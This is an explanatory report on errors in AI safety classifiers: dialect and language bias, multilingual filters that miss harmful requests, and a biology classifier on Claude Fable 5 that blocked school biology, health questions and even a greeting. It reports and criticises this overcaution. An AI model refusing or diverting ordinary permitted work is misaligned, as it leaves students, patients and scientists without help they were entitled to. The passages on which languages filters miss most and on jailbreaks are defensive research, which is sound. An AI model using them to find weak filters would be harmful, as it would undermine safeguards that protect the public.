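A classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts it to match those labels as closely as possible, without separating what a text means from how it is written. If a spelling or grammatical pattern is more common in the examples labelled harmful, the classifier will match the labels better by giving that pattern some weight.

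A simple kind of classifier treats each word as a separate piece of evidence:

odds of harm after seeing the word = odds before × (share of harmful examples with the word ÷ share of harmless examples with the word)

Suppose "finna", an African American English word for "about to", appears in 2% of the harmful examples and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The word then multiplies the odds of harm by four. If the rest of a sentence suggests a 20% chance of harm, the odds are 1 to 4, and "finna" raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%. A filter that blocks at 50% blocks the sentence, although the word has nothing to do with harm. Modern classifiers combine words in much more complicated ways, but training still rewards them for treating dialect as a sign of harm when the two are correlated in the data.

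Missing training examples cause the opposite error, in which harmful requests go undetected. A classifier trained without any requests for weapons in Igbo, a Nigerian language, may give such a request a low score and let it through.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports both errors in early versions of an open filter that covers 46 languages. A version trained only on English missed harmful requests far more often in other languages than in English. For another version, the developers translated the harmful examples but not the harmless ones. That version treated any non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

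### Early evidence from social media

Researchers first documented this problem in filters for offensive posts. According to the history in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that widely used collections of labelled tweets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

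Part of the error came from the people who labelled the tweets. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. A later study by Sap and others found that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Collecting more examples therefore helps only if the labellers understand them.

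The problem has persisted. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model and found that it flagged more harmless text in African American English than in standard English at every threshold. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a similar bias in models that label emotions. One model, SpanEmo, detected emotions that weren't there in 25% of cases when a text had few dialect features and in 60% when it had many. The best models tended to label African American English as angry or disgusted too often and as joyful too rarely. These models are not misuse filters, but a threat filter that mistakes a joke for anger would flag people who had made no threat.

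Raw gaps in error rates between groups can also mislead. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. But the groups had different test sentences, and eight of GLM's 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. With the same sentences for every group, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Differences in how often models missed hate speech mostly remained. The study tested whom a sentence is about, not its dialect, but dialect studies need the same care. Although the control explains much of the gap, people who use reclaimed slurs among themselves still get flagged.

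### Writing style mistaken for machine text

Programs that try to detect AI-written text have made a related mistake. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written by people. The detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, but they wrongly labelled as AI-written more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The study also appears in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

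The researchers traced the errors to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate likely words, and so does writing by people with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, far fewer were flagged. Simplifying the words in the American essays caused more of them to be flagged. This is good evidence that word choice caused many of the errors, because the essays otherwise stayed much the same.

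Turnitin replied that its own AI detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors misclassify autistic people's writing as AI text.

The largest later study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), used 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. About three quarters dated from before 2023, so the researchers could treat any AI flag on those as a mistake.

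Six of the 13 open detectors in the study wrongly flagged more than 85% of the older originals, and four flagged fewer than 1%. The highest rates are partly due to the researchers using the same cut-off of 0.5 for every detector. These rates cannot show bias against non-native writers, because the study had no comparable documents by native speakers, and a detector with a high rate might flag those just as often.

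The effect of editing is more informative because the author and content stayed the same. The detector MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions, while LastDE+'s rate rose from 19.9% to 27.3%. Non-native English therefore doesn't always look more like machine text, and a writer who pays an editor to satisfy one detector may be flagged by another. An AI company that looked for automated accounts by how mechanical their prompts sounded would risk similar errors.

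### Four studies from 2026

Four studies tested filters and models closer to those AI companies use. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) examined filters for image generators. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared how chat models treat users who write in a dialect with how they treat users who state their race or nationality. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested chat models with the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlobalLies, a collection of requests for false news articles.

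Some of the results seem to contradict each other, partly because the studies measure different errors.

| Study | Languages or dialects | Main systems | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Five English dialects, Bavarian, Egyptian Arabic | Three text filters, including one from OpenAI | Harmless requests flagged and harmful requests missed |
| Haq and Saldías | African American English, Singaporean English | Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 | Harmless requests refused |
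| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12 South Asian languages | Ten chat models | Mainly inconsistency, plus some refusals of harmless requests |
| Khan and colleagues | Eight languages | Three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open filter | Harmful requests missed |

### Harmless requests that get flagged

Kim and colleagues started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,400 described harmless scenes such as food, animals and landscapes, and 2,216 asked for harmful or otherwise risky images. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite every prompt in five other varieties of English, then ran all the versions through three filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API, a service for software developers.

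| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | LatentGuard: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
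| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

Even in standard English, NSFW-T flagged almost one in six harmless prompts. It flagged twice as many in African American English and nearly three times as many in Chicano English, a variety that many Mexican Americans speak. But the rate for Indian English was the same as for standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was half as high. NSFW-T was therefore reacting to particular features of some dialects, not to every departure from standard English.

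The researchers also tested whether unfamiliar spelling alone could explain the result. They added random typos to the standard English prompts until a language model's numerical representation of the text had shifted as much as it did for the dialect version. The typos barely changed how many harmless prompts NSFW-T flagged. For example, a prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 for harm in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

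LatentGuard was more likely to miss a harmful request in standard English than the same request in dialect. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts, so the unfairness lies in the extra misses in standard English. LatentGuard also flagged about twice as many harmless prompts in African American English, but typos alone produced most of that increase.

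A filter can burden users without refusing their requests. PromptGuard, another tool in the study, steers the image generator away from harmful content. By an automated measure, it spoiled about 20% of harmless images requested in standard English and 40–50% of those requested in the dialects. The measure does not distinguish censorship from a general loss of image quality, but in both cases the user gets the wrong image without an explanation.

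Haq and Saldías seem to have found the opposite for African American English. They gave two models 2,219 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others left this out and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. Qwen never refused. Gemma refused much more often when the user claimed to be Black, and the researchers concluded that dialect worked as a "jailbreak" that weakened the model's safeguards.

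The counts do not really support that name. Nearly 98% of Gemma's refusals were what the researchers call soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt. There were 630 when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity. So most of the drop from 630 to 116 came from leaving out the identity statement, and African American English drew slightly more refusals than standard English. Only Singlish drew clearly fewer, with 16.

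The study also included no malicious requests, so it cannot show that dialect helps abusers get past safeguards. Because the prompts were unfinished sentences, asking for the rest was often reasonable. The study does show that a stated identity can change how a model treats a harmless request. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. Earlier research that Haq and Saldías cite found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often from users whose profiles described weak English.

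The two dialect studies are therefore compatible. NSFW-T scored a prompt written entirely in dialect, and had apparently learned to link some of the dialect's features with harm. Gemma, a chat model that itself decides whether to answer, received only a short instruction in dialect, followed by a passage of standard English.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri offer a smaller piece of evidence from a test that included 125 harmless prompts in each language, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 refused 33.6% in Hindi. Both are small, old models. Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini, both larger commercial products, had the lowest refusal rates on these prompts.

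### Harmful requests that pass

OpenAI's Moderation API erred in the opposite direction from NSFW-T. It flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any variety of English, but caught significantly fewer harmful ones in four of the five dialects. The share caught fell most for Jamaican English, from 30.0% to 25.4%, and typos alone accounted for more than half of that drop. The API also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% versus 31.9%), and slightly fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic.

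All these rates are low partly because about a third of the harmful prompts asked for things like logos, cartoon characters and political figures, which a general filter for violence, hate or sexual content may not be designed to catch. That doesn't explain the gaps between dialects, since every dialect had the same prompts. A plausible reason is that the API detects harm by its usual wording, so it detects less when the wording changes. OpenAI would have to examine its training data to confirm this.

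Differences between languages can be much larger. Khan and colleagues collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and turned them into 440 templates, such as an article about an outbreak of Marburg virus in a chosen country. They filled in the templates for countries around the world and translated them to produce 669,280 requests in eight languages. Llama Guard 3, the newest version they tested, flagged 42.6% of the requests in English, 37.8% in French, 33.8% in Turkish and 31.9% in Persian, but only 9.1% in Igbo.

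More than half of the requests passed even in English, partly because many kinds of false claim don't fit Llama Guard's categories. One template, for instance, concerned a supposed fall in full-time jobs, which is neither defamation nor a lie about voting. But the same requests appeared in every language, so the categories alone cannot explain why Llama Guard did so badly in Igbo.

Llama Guard 3 flagged more requests in Urdu (50.3%) and Arabic (46.7%) than in English. It may be better at recognising false news in those languages, or it may be more likely to flag any text in them. Khan and colleagues did not run harmless requests through Llama Guard, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The early version of HaloGuard that flagged a remark about the weather would have scored highly on this test in any non-Latin script.

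Missed requests matter more when the model behind the filter also complies. In a smaller test, GPT-4o wrote the false article for nearly every Urdu request, and Llama 3.3 did the same for Nepali. People who read those languages could then face more convincing false news, even if they never use a chatbot. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgments of the answers, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, depending on the type of harm.

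### Why inconsistency is hard to interpret

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 languages, and GPT-4o labelled every response safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. In their best-known result, a model's responses to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure does not directly measure either error.

This sounds worse than it is, because agreement across 12 languages is a strict test. If each response had an independent 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only about 12% of the time. The labels also overlap. Under its instructions, GPT-4o could label an appropriate refusal either "safe" or a "refusal", so two equally good responses could count as inconsistent. It also had to label factually wrong answers unsafe, so a model with poor Odia could seem dangerous when it had only made factual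 mistakes.

The inconsistency was partly systematic. Models did better in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, where they more often refused or gave ambiguous answers. Human reviewers agreed moderately with GPT-4o's labels. The result is a good reason to test each of these languages separately for both kinds of error, but it does not show which kind is more common.

### Better training data

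The most direct remedy is to train classifiers on harmless and harmful examples from every language and dialect they will be used on. Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining the type of model behind NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, the false positive rates for the dialects differed from the rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training set, the difference fell to about 0.1 points.

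One percent of that training set was only about 40 prompts. So few were probably enough because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, which made their style very uniform. Real speakers vary much more and mix dialects. No native speakers checked the prompts. The experiment is strong evidence that unbalanced data can cause the bias, but weaker evidence of how much data a company would need to remove it.

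Kim and colleagues also tried showing the model the few available dialect examples more often. When dialect made up 0.5% of the data, this reduced the average gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points, although the results varied widely between training runs. A more sophisticated method that focused on the worst-served group added almost no further improvement.

HaloGuard's developers now pair each basic harmful example with a harmless one on the same topic and translate both. When an early training mix contained too many harmless translations, the classifier missed more harmful requests in English.

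*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested chat models on harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones, before and after safety training in many languages. Llama's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 25% to zero in Amharic, and from 22% to 4.9% in Basque, although the training had included no Basque. These results are encouraging for languages with little data, but only if the model still refuses harmful requests, since a model that never refused anything would also score zero.

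Good examples are hard to get for the languages that need them most. Research that Haq and Saldías cite found that African American English made up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, and that automated filters for quality and toxicity were disproportionately likely to remove it. Projects such as *AfriGuard* (2026), which trains a filter on data in ten African languages, can help fill such gaps.

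### Different thresholds

A company could also require a higher score before blocking text in a dialect that its classifier tends to misjudge. Changing the threshold for everyone would not remove the disparity, because *How AI Fails* found more false positives in African American English at every setting. Separate thresholds could equalise the false positive rates, but when abuse rates differ between dialects, equal error rates mean unequal precision, as an earlier section explained.

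The company could set a separate threshold for each dialect without retraining anything. But it would first have to identify the dialect, which is difficult in a short message or when someone mixes two dialects. It would also have to guess something about users' backgrounds to treat them fairly. And abusers could write in whichever dialect had the most lenient threshold.

Changing the threshold also doesn't make a classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If both get low scores in Igbo, a lower threshold will flag more of both. HaloGuard sets a separate threshold for each category of harm, not each language, and uses balanced training data to address language differences. It seems better to start with the training data and use separate thresholds for each language only as a temporary fix when the gap between languages is large and well measured.

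### Translation before classification

Translating a request into standard English lets a company use its best classifier for every language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared this with classifying the original text. When both approaches used the same classifier, translation gave better results in 12 of 16 languages. Translation was also often better when no classifier trained for the task was available.

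Kim and colleagues have indirect evidence that translating prompts into standard English could help with dialects. They translated their dialect prompts back into standard English to check that the meaning hadn't changed. OpenAI's Moderation API gave the translated version and the original standard prompt the same result 98.9% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, since the API flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in any version, but agreement on the harmful prompts was still 97.8%.

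Translation adds errors of its own, more in some languages than in others. HaloGuard's developers found that models tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose, which could make a threat sound milder or remove the joking tone from a harmless remark. One model produced repetitive nonsense in more than a quarter of its Yoruba translations. Another refused to translate harmful material into Swahili, and an automated check rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations into Amharic. A company that relies on translation would therefore do best to keep the original text for a second check, at least before taking serious action.

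### Published error rates

Tests of open classifiers do not measure the error rates of the private systems used in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. NSFW-T dates from 2022 and is very small by current standards, while Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude, which handle many languages well. Private systems may therefore be much fairer than open ones, or they may have weaknesses that nobody outside the company knows about. The only private filter in these four studies is OpenAI's Moderation API, which developers use for their own products, so its results may not match those of the filters in ChatGPT.

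Even with access to a private system, outsiders would struggle to measure its error rate if errors were rare. Anthropic reported that its newer classifier system refused about one harmless query in 2,000. At that rate, a test with 2,000 harmless requests in Igbo would produce one error on average. A reasonably precise estimate needs about 100 errors, which would take about 200,000 harmless requests. The 0.2% rate for OpenAI's API in standard English came from five of 2,400 prompts, far too few to reveal a modest difference between dialects.

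An AI company can measure false positives much more easily because it already has the traffic. It could ask fluent speakers to review a sample of flagged requests in each language, estimate how many requests were flagged by mistake, and divide that by the total number of requests in the language. Because abuse is rare, the total is close to the number of harmless requests. For languages with few users, the company could combine several months of data.

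Missed harmful requests are harder to count, because reviewers would have to search through a huge amount of unflagged traffic. A company could instead test its filters with a fixed set of harmful requests in each language, as Khan and colleagues did. It should report both missed requests and false positives, since a filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. For this reason, *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of filters, highlights low false positive rates only for filters that catch at least half of the harmful requests.

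The best objection to publishing these figures is that they would show abusers which languages have the weakest filters. That is a reason to give the detailed miss rates only to regulators or outside auditors, though anyone can already find weak spots by translating a request and trying it. The false positive rates would help abusers much less, and publishing them would let speakers of Igbo, Persian or Punjabi find out whether a company's filters block them more often than they block English speakers.

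## Biology words

When a classifier misjudges a dialect, the error is usually an unintended result of gaps in its training data. By contrast, Anthropic deliberately sent nearly every biology request to a weaker model when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, whether the request was about a dangerous virus or giraffes' necks. Biological vocabulary is a proxy signal for an interest in biological weapons, but the people who use it most are students, patients, doctors and scientists.

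### How the filter worked

Fable 5 launched on June 9 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons, but on Fable 5, most requests about biology or chemistry triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model.

To build the classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. It then trains a smaller model on examples developed from these rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes requests as points on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with research that could serve either purpose in between. Anthropic put the classifier's boundary well inside the harmless part of the line. It calls the harmless requests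 on the blocked side of the boundary a "safety margin".

The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier slightly misjudges. It also weakens jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request just past the boundary usually unlocks only something harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which explains the margin for cybersecurity, says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

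In the web and phone apps, Opus 4.8 answered and a notice explained the switch. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had set up a fallback. In Claude Code, the switch happened automatically, but the tool recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

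### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic says it knew the filter would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while refining the classifier. Anthropic accepted the extra false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the underlying model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the few experts who can develop new weapons, but this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one test, the model beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. Gene therapies use this kind of virus to carry genes into cells, and the same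 skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

You often can't tell from the wording of a request whether a person has a harmful or a legitimate purpose in mind. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

A little algebra shows why a company in this position might block a lot. Let p be the probability that a request comes from someone building a weapon, H the extra harm if Fable 5 answers instead of the weaker model, and c the cost of a needless fallback to a harmless user. Blocking is the better choice when

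p × H > (1 − p) × c

If H is ten million times c, blocking is worthwhile whenever p is above about one in ten million. A fallback makes c smaller than a refusal would, so blocking is worthwhile at even lower values of p.

But H is only the harm that Fable 5 adds. For a textbook question about natural selection, H is zero because Opus 4.8 or any library can answer it equally well, so no value of p justifies the block. The inequality therefore supports a strict filter for advanced laboratory work, but not for homework. Anthropic's defence depends on its claim that it could not yet reliably tell the two apart, especially when abusers tried to disguise laboratory work as homework.

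The argument that the filter was better than a delay is fairly persuasive. If Anthropic had held the model back, biologists would have had no Fable 5 either, so the filter left them no worse off and gave everyone else the model sooner. But Anthropic could also have launched with a better filter. It later fixed much of the problem in several weeks, largely by writing detailed exceptions for harmless uses into the classifier's rules, and it could have written at least the obvious ones, such as school biology, before the launch.

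### The 120-question test

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test from the launch week, showed how broad the filter was. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions for testing AI models. They sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the answer. They then sent the same questions to Opus 4.8.

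| Subject | Questions that Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Those that Fable 5 blocked included one on why an environmental change might favour tall giraffes, one on which senses detect chemicals, and one on how quickly muscles recover their energy stores after hard exercise.

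The most quoted result is that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology. This gap could easily be luck. If the classifier blocked both subjects at the same rate, samples of 15 questions would still produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The first 15 questions in a file also may not be typical of the subject.

Combining the three ordinary science subjects gives a more reliable comparison. Fable 5 blocked 32 of their 45 questions (71%), compared with 73% for virology, so the classifier barely distinguished coursework from the field that worried Anthropic most. It blocked none of the 45 questions on unrelated subjects, though with a sample that small, the true rate could still be a few percent.

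The overall figure of 36% means little by itself because it depends on the mix of subjects the testers chose. The test also reflects the classifier at one point in time, and Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model.

In this set-up, each block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. One such error can stop a whole chain of AI agents, even if only one of them has come across a biology question.

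### Health questions

Few people need Fable 5 to answer tidy exam questions. A larger study used health questions that ordinary people ask search engines. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 of these into Fable 5 by hand from June 9 to 12, each in a new chat. They took the questions alphabetically from a public collection of 3,173 because the government's order to suspend the model left them only four days.

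Fable 5 sent 243 of the 500 questions (49%) to Opus 4.8. Alphabetical order groups questions that begin with the same words, so the sample was not random. But when the researchers reweighted the results to match the whole collection, the rate stayed between 47% and 49%.

The rate varied a lot by topic. The classifier flagged 32 of 36 questions about cancer, 23 of 29 about pregnancy and reproduction, and 34 of 50 about infectious disease, but only 5 of 19 about mental health. Words that frightened people use were among the strongest predictors. Questions with "survive" triggered the fallback in 21 of 22 cases, and questions with "cured" did in 47 of 54. The weaker model answered a question about whether ovarian cancer is survivable, but Fable 5 answered one about how to stop heart palpitations.

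This does not mean that the classifier worked from a list of forbidden words. "Does a lump mean cancer?" did not trigger a fallback. Neither did a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, although the same question about low blood pressure did. Only 1 of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment triggered a fallback, perhaps because such questions seldom name a disease. The researchers did not reword any question and try it again, so they cannot separate the effect of wording from that of topic.

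Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller Google model, declined to answer 95 of the same questions. Only 25 of those were among the 243 that triggered a fallback on Fable 5. If both systems had been responding to real danger, the two sets should have overlapped much more. But the outcomes are not equivalent, because Gemini gave no answer, while Fable 5 handed the question to another model.

Adiniaev and colleagues did not record what Opus 4.8 then said, so the study cannot show that anyone got a worse answer. The difference was probably small for most of these questions. The researchers worried more about another 21 questions, which Fable 5 began to answer before a safety check cut it off. Someone who reads only the first half of an answer about a symptom may miss a qualification that would have come later.

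### Flagged at "hello"

Mike Famulare is a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, which studies how diseases spread. On launch day he filed issue 66657 on Claude Code's public page for reporting faults. Claburn (2026) quotes the report in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Famulare wrote that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message of "essentially every session on my account", including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Claude had not yet opened any files or used any tools.

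Since the greeting was obviously harmless, Famulare looked at what else Claude Code was sending. Every request includes a long preamble that the user doesn't write, with general instructions, descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and the names of any connectors, which link Claude to outside databases. One of Famulare's connectors was called IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections. After seeing the same result in six sessions in a row, he concluded that the classifier was scoring this preamble and not his own words, according to Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-review software.

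The explanation is plausible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* confirms that the checks on Fable 5, like those on Opus 5, cover material from connectors as well as what the user types. The 120-question test, which also ran through Claude Code, offers indirect support. All 45 of its questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics got through, so the preamble that everyone sends was apparently not enough to trigger the classifier. Something particular to Famulare's set-up probably triggered it. Removing the connectors and typing "hello" again would help check this, but neither Claburn nor Hyrax mentions such a test, and Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the diagnosis.

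If Famulare was right that the names of his health databases triggered the classifier, it in effect flagged him for his profession, and rewording his requests could not have helped. He had to work out that the names were the problem, and then he would have had to disconnect databases he needed for his work. A student whose question about giraffes triggers a fallback can at least see which words might be responsible.

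Other people had similar trouble with work that involved biology only indirectly. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data, in another programming language. He had written a detailed plan with testing instructions, but Fable 5 immediately flagged it and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. The job was software engineering, and Opus models had already helped Patro move several of his laboratory's other programs to the new language. Claburn also lists a request that Anthropic allow Fable 5 to be used for laboratory management software that does no research.

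A fallback hurts these users more than it hurts someone with an exam question. Anthropic advertised that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. Rewriting a large program is long and complex, and so is much of the work of modelling an epidemic.

### How an average can hide a profession

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covered all the classifiers together, and it can be accurate even if they trigger in nearly every session for people like Famulare.

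Let w be a group's share of all sessions, r the fallback rate in that group and s the rate for everyone else. Then

average = w × r + (1 − w) × s

A hypothetical group that accounts for 2% of sessions can add at most two percentage points to the average fallback rate, even if every one of its sessions triggers a fallback.

| Group | Sessions | With a fallback | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95% |
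| Everything else | 980,000 | 19,600 | 2% |
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 38,600 | 3.9% |

The company in this example could truthfully report a fallback rate below 4%. About half of all fallbacks would still occur in 2% of the sessions, and a biologist would be almost 50 times as likely as anyone else to encounter one.

Benchmark results from June show the same thing. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on each of its tests, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on its overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the science questions, and Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly,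 which is more evidence that using a fallback loses little accuracy on short questions.

Counting by session also makes the rate hard to compare with other figures. Adiniaev and colleagues counted single questions, and they note that their 49% and Anthropic's 5% measure different things. Each question in a session is another chance to trigger a fallback. If each health question independently has a 49% chance, a session with three of them has an 87% chance of at least one fallback. Because the switch lasts until the user reverses it, a fallback at the first message counts once but can affect an afternoon's work.

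Anthropic has published more informative numbers for a separate safeguard, which targets the use of Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. It estimated that the affected traffic was 0.03% of the total and was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of it or more. They probably sent more than average, so the true figure may be lower, but readers can still tell that a few organisations bear nearly all of the burden.

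Anthropic could report a similar figure for biology: the share of regular users who get a fallback in more than half of their sessions. It would not need to know anyone's job to do this. The figure would include accounts like Famulare's, which can't be seen in the average.

### The August revision

Within days of the launch, Anthropic said on its developer account that it was tuning the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests, and it asked users to report mistakes. It released an improved biology classifier on August 6. By then Fable 5 had been available for about six weeks in total, because the export controls had kept it offline for most of June.

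Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks. Requests that the classifier still flags go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one used at launch.

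Anthropic brought the improvement to its own apps and developer platform first, while customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait. Anthropic's help page still listed those services as "to follow" in September or later, though that line may have been out of date. In the meantime, a patient using the Claude app could get an answer from Fable 5 that a hospital using the same model through a cloud company could not.

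The 85% drop in fallbacks is another average. Suppose 90 of every 100 fallbacks before August came from health and school questions and 10 from professional research. If the new classifier eliminated 85 of the health and school fallbacks and none of the research ones, fallbacks would fall by 85%, but professional biologists would notice no difference. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's description suggests a similar pattern. A large fraction of requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development.

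Anthropic would not count most of those blocks as errors. It calls a block a false positive when the classifier fires on something outside the area it is meant to cover, and that area includes legitimate research that could also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic therefore counts a fallback triggered by a vaccine researcher's request as a correct detection, though this report counts it as a false positive. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in September that biology was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates while still advising biologists to use another model. The researcher may also have to pay for the blocked request.

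The 85% cut in fallbacks also does not establish that the classifier got better at telling requests apart, because making it more lenient would reduce fallbacks too. Anthropic says that the classifier did get better, and that it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. It has not published how many of those the old and new versions miss. Outsiders could measure how often the new version flags harmless requests fairly easily by repeating the June tests. The 120-question test comes with its questions and scripts, and Adiniaev and colleagues recommend running their questions again on the later version. If the 85% cut applied evenly to those questions, the fallback rate would drop from 49% to about 7%.

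The case for blocking virology is much stronger than the case for blocking school biology was. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off several researchers whose work looked close to weapons research. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades the immune system, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. It closed the accounts because the researchers had combined sensitive work with efforts to hide their location and the purpose of the work.

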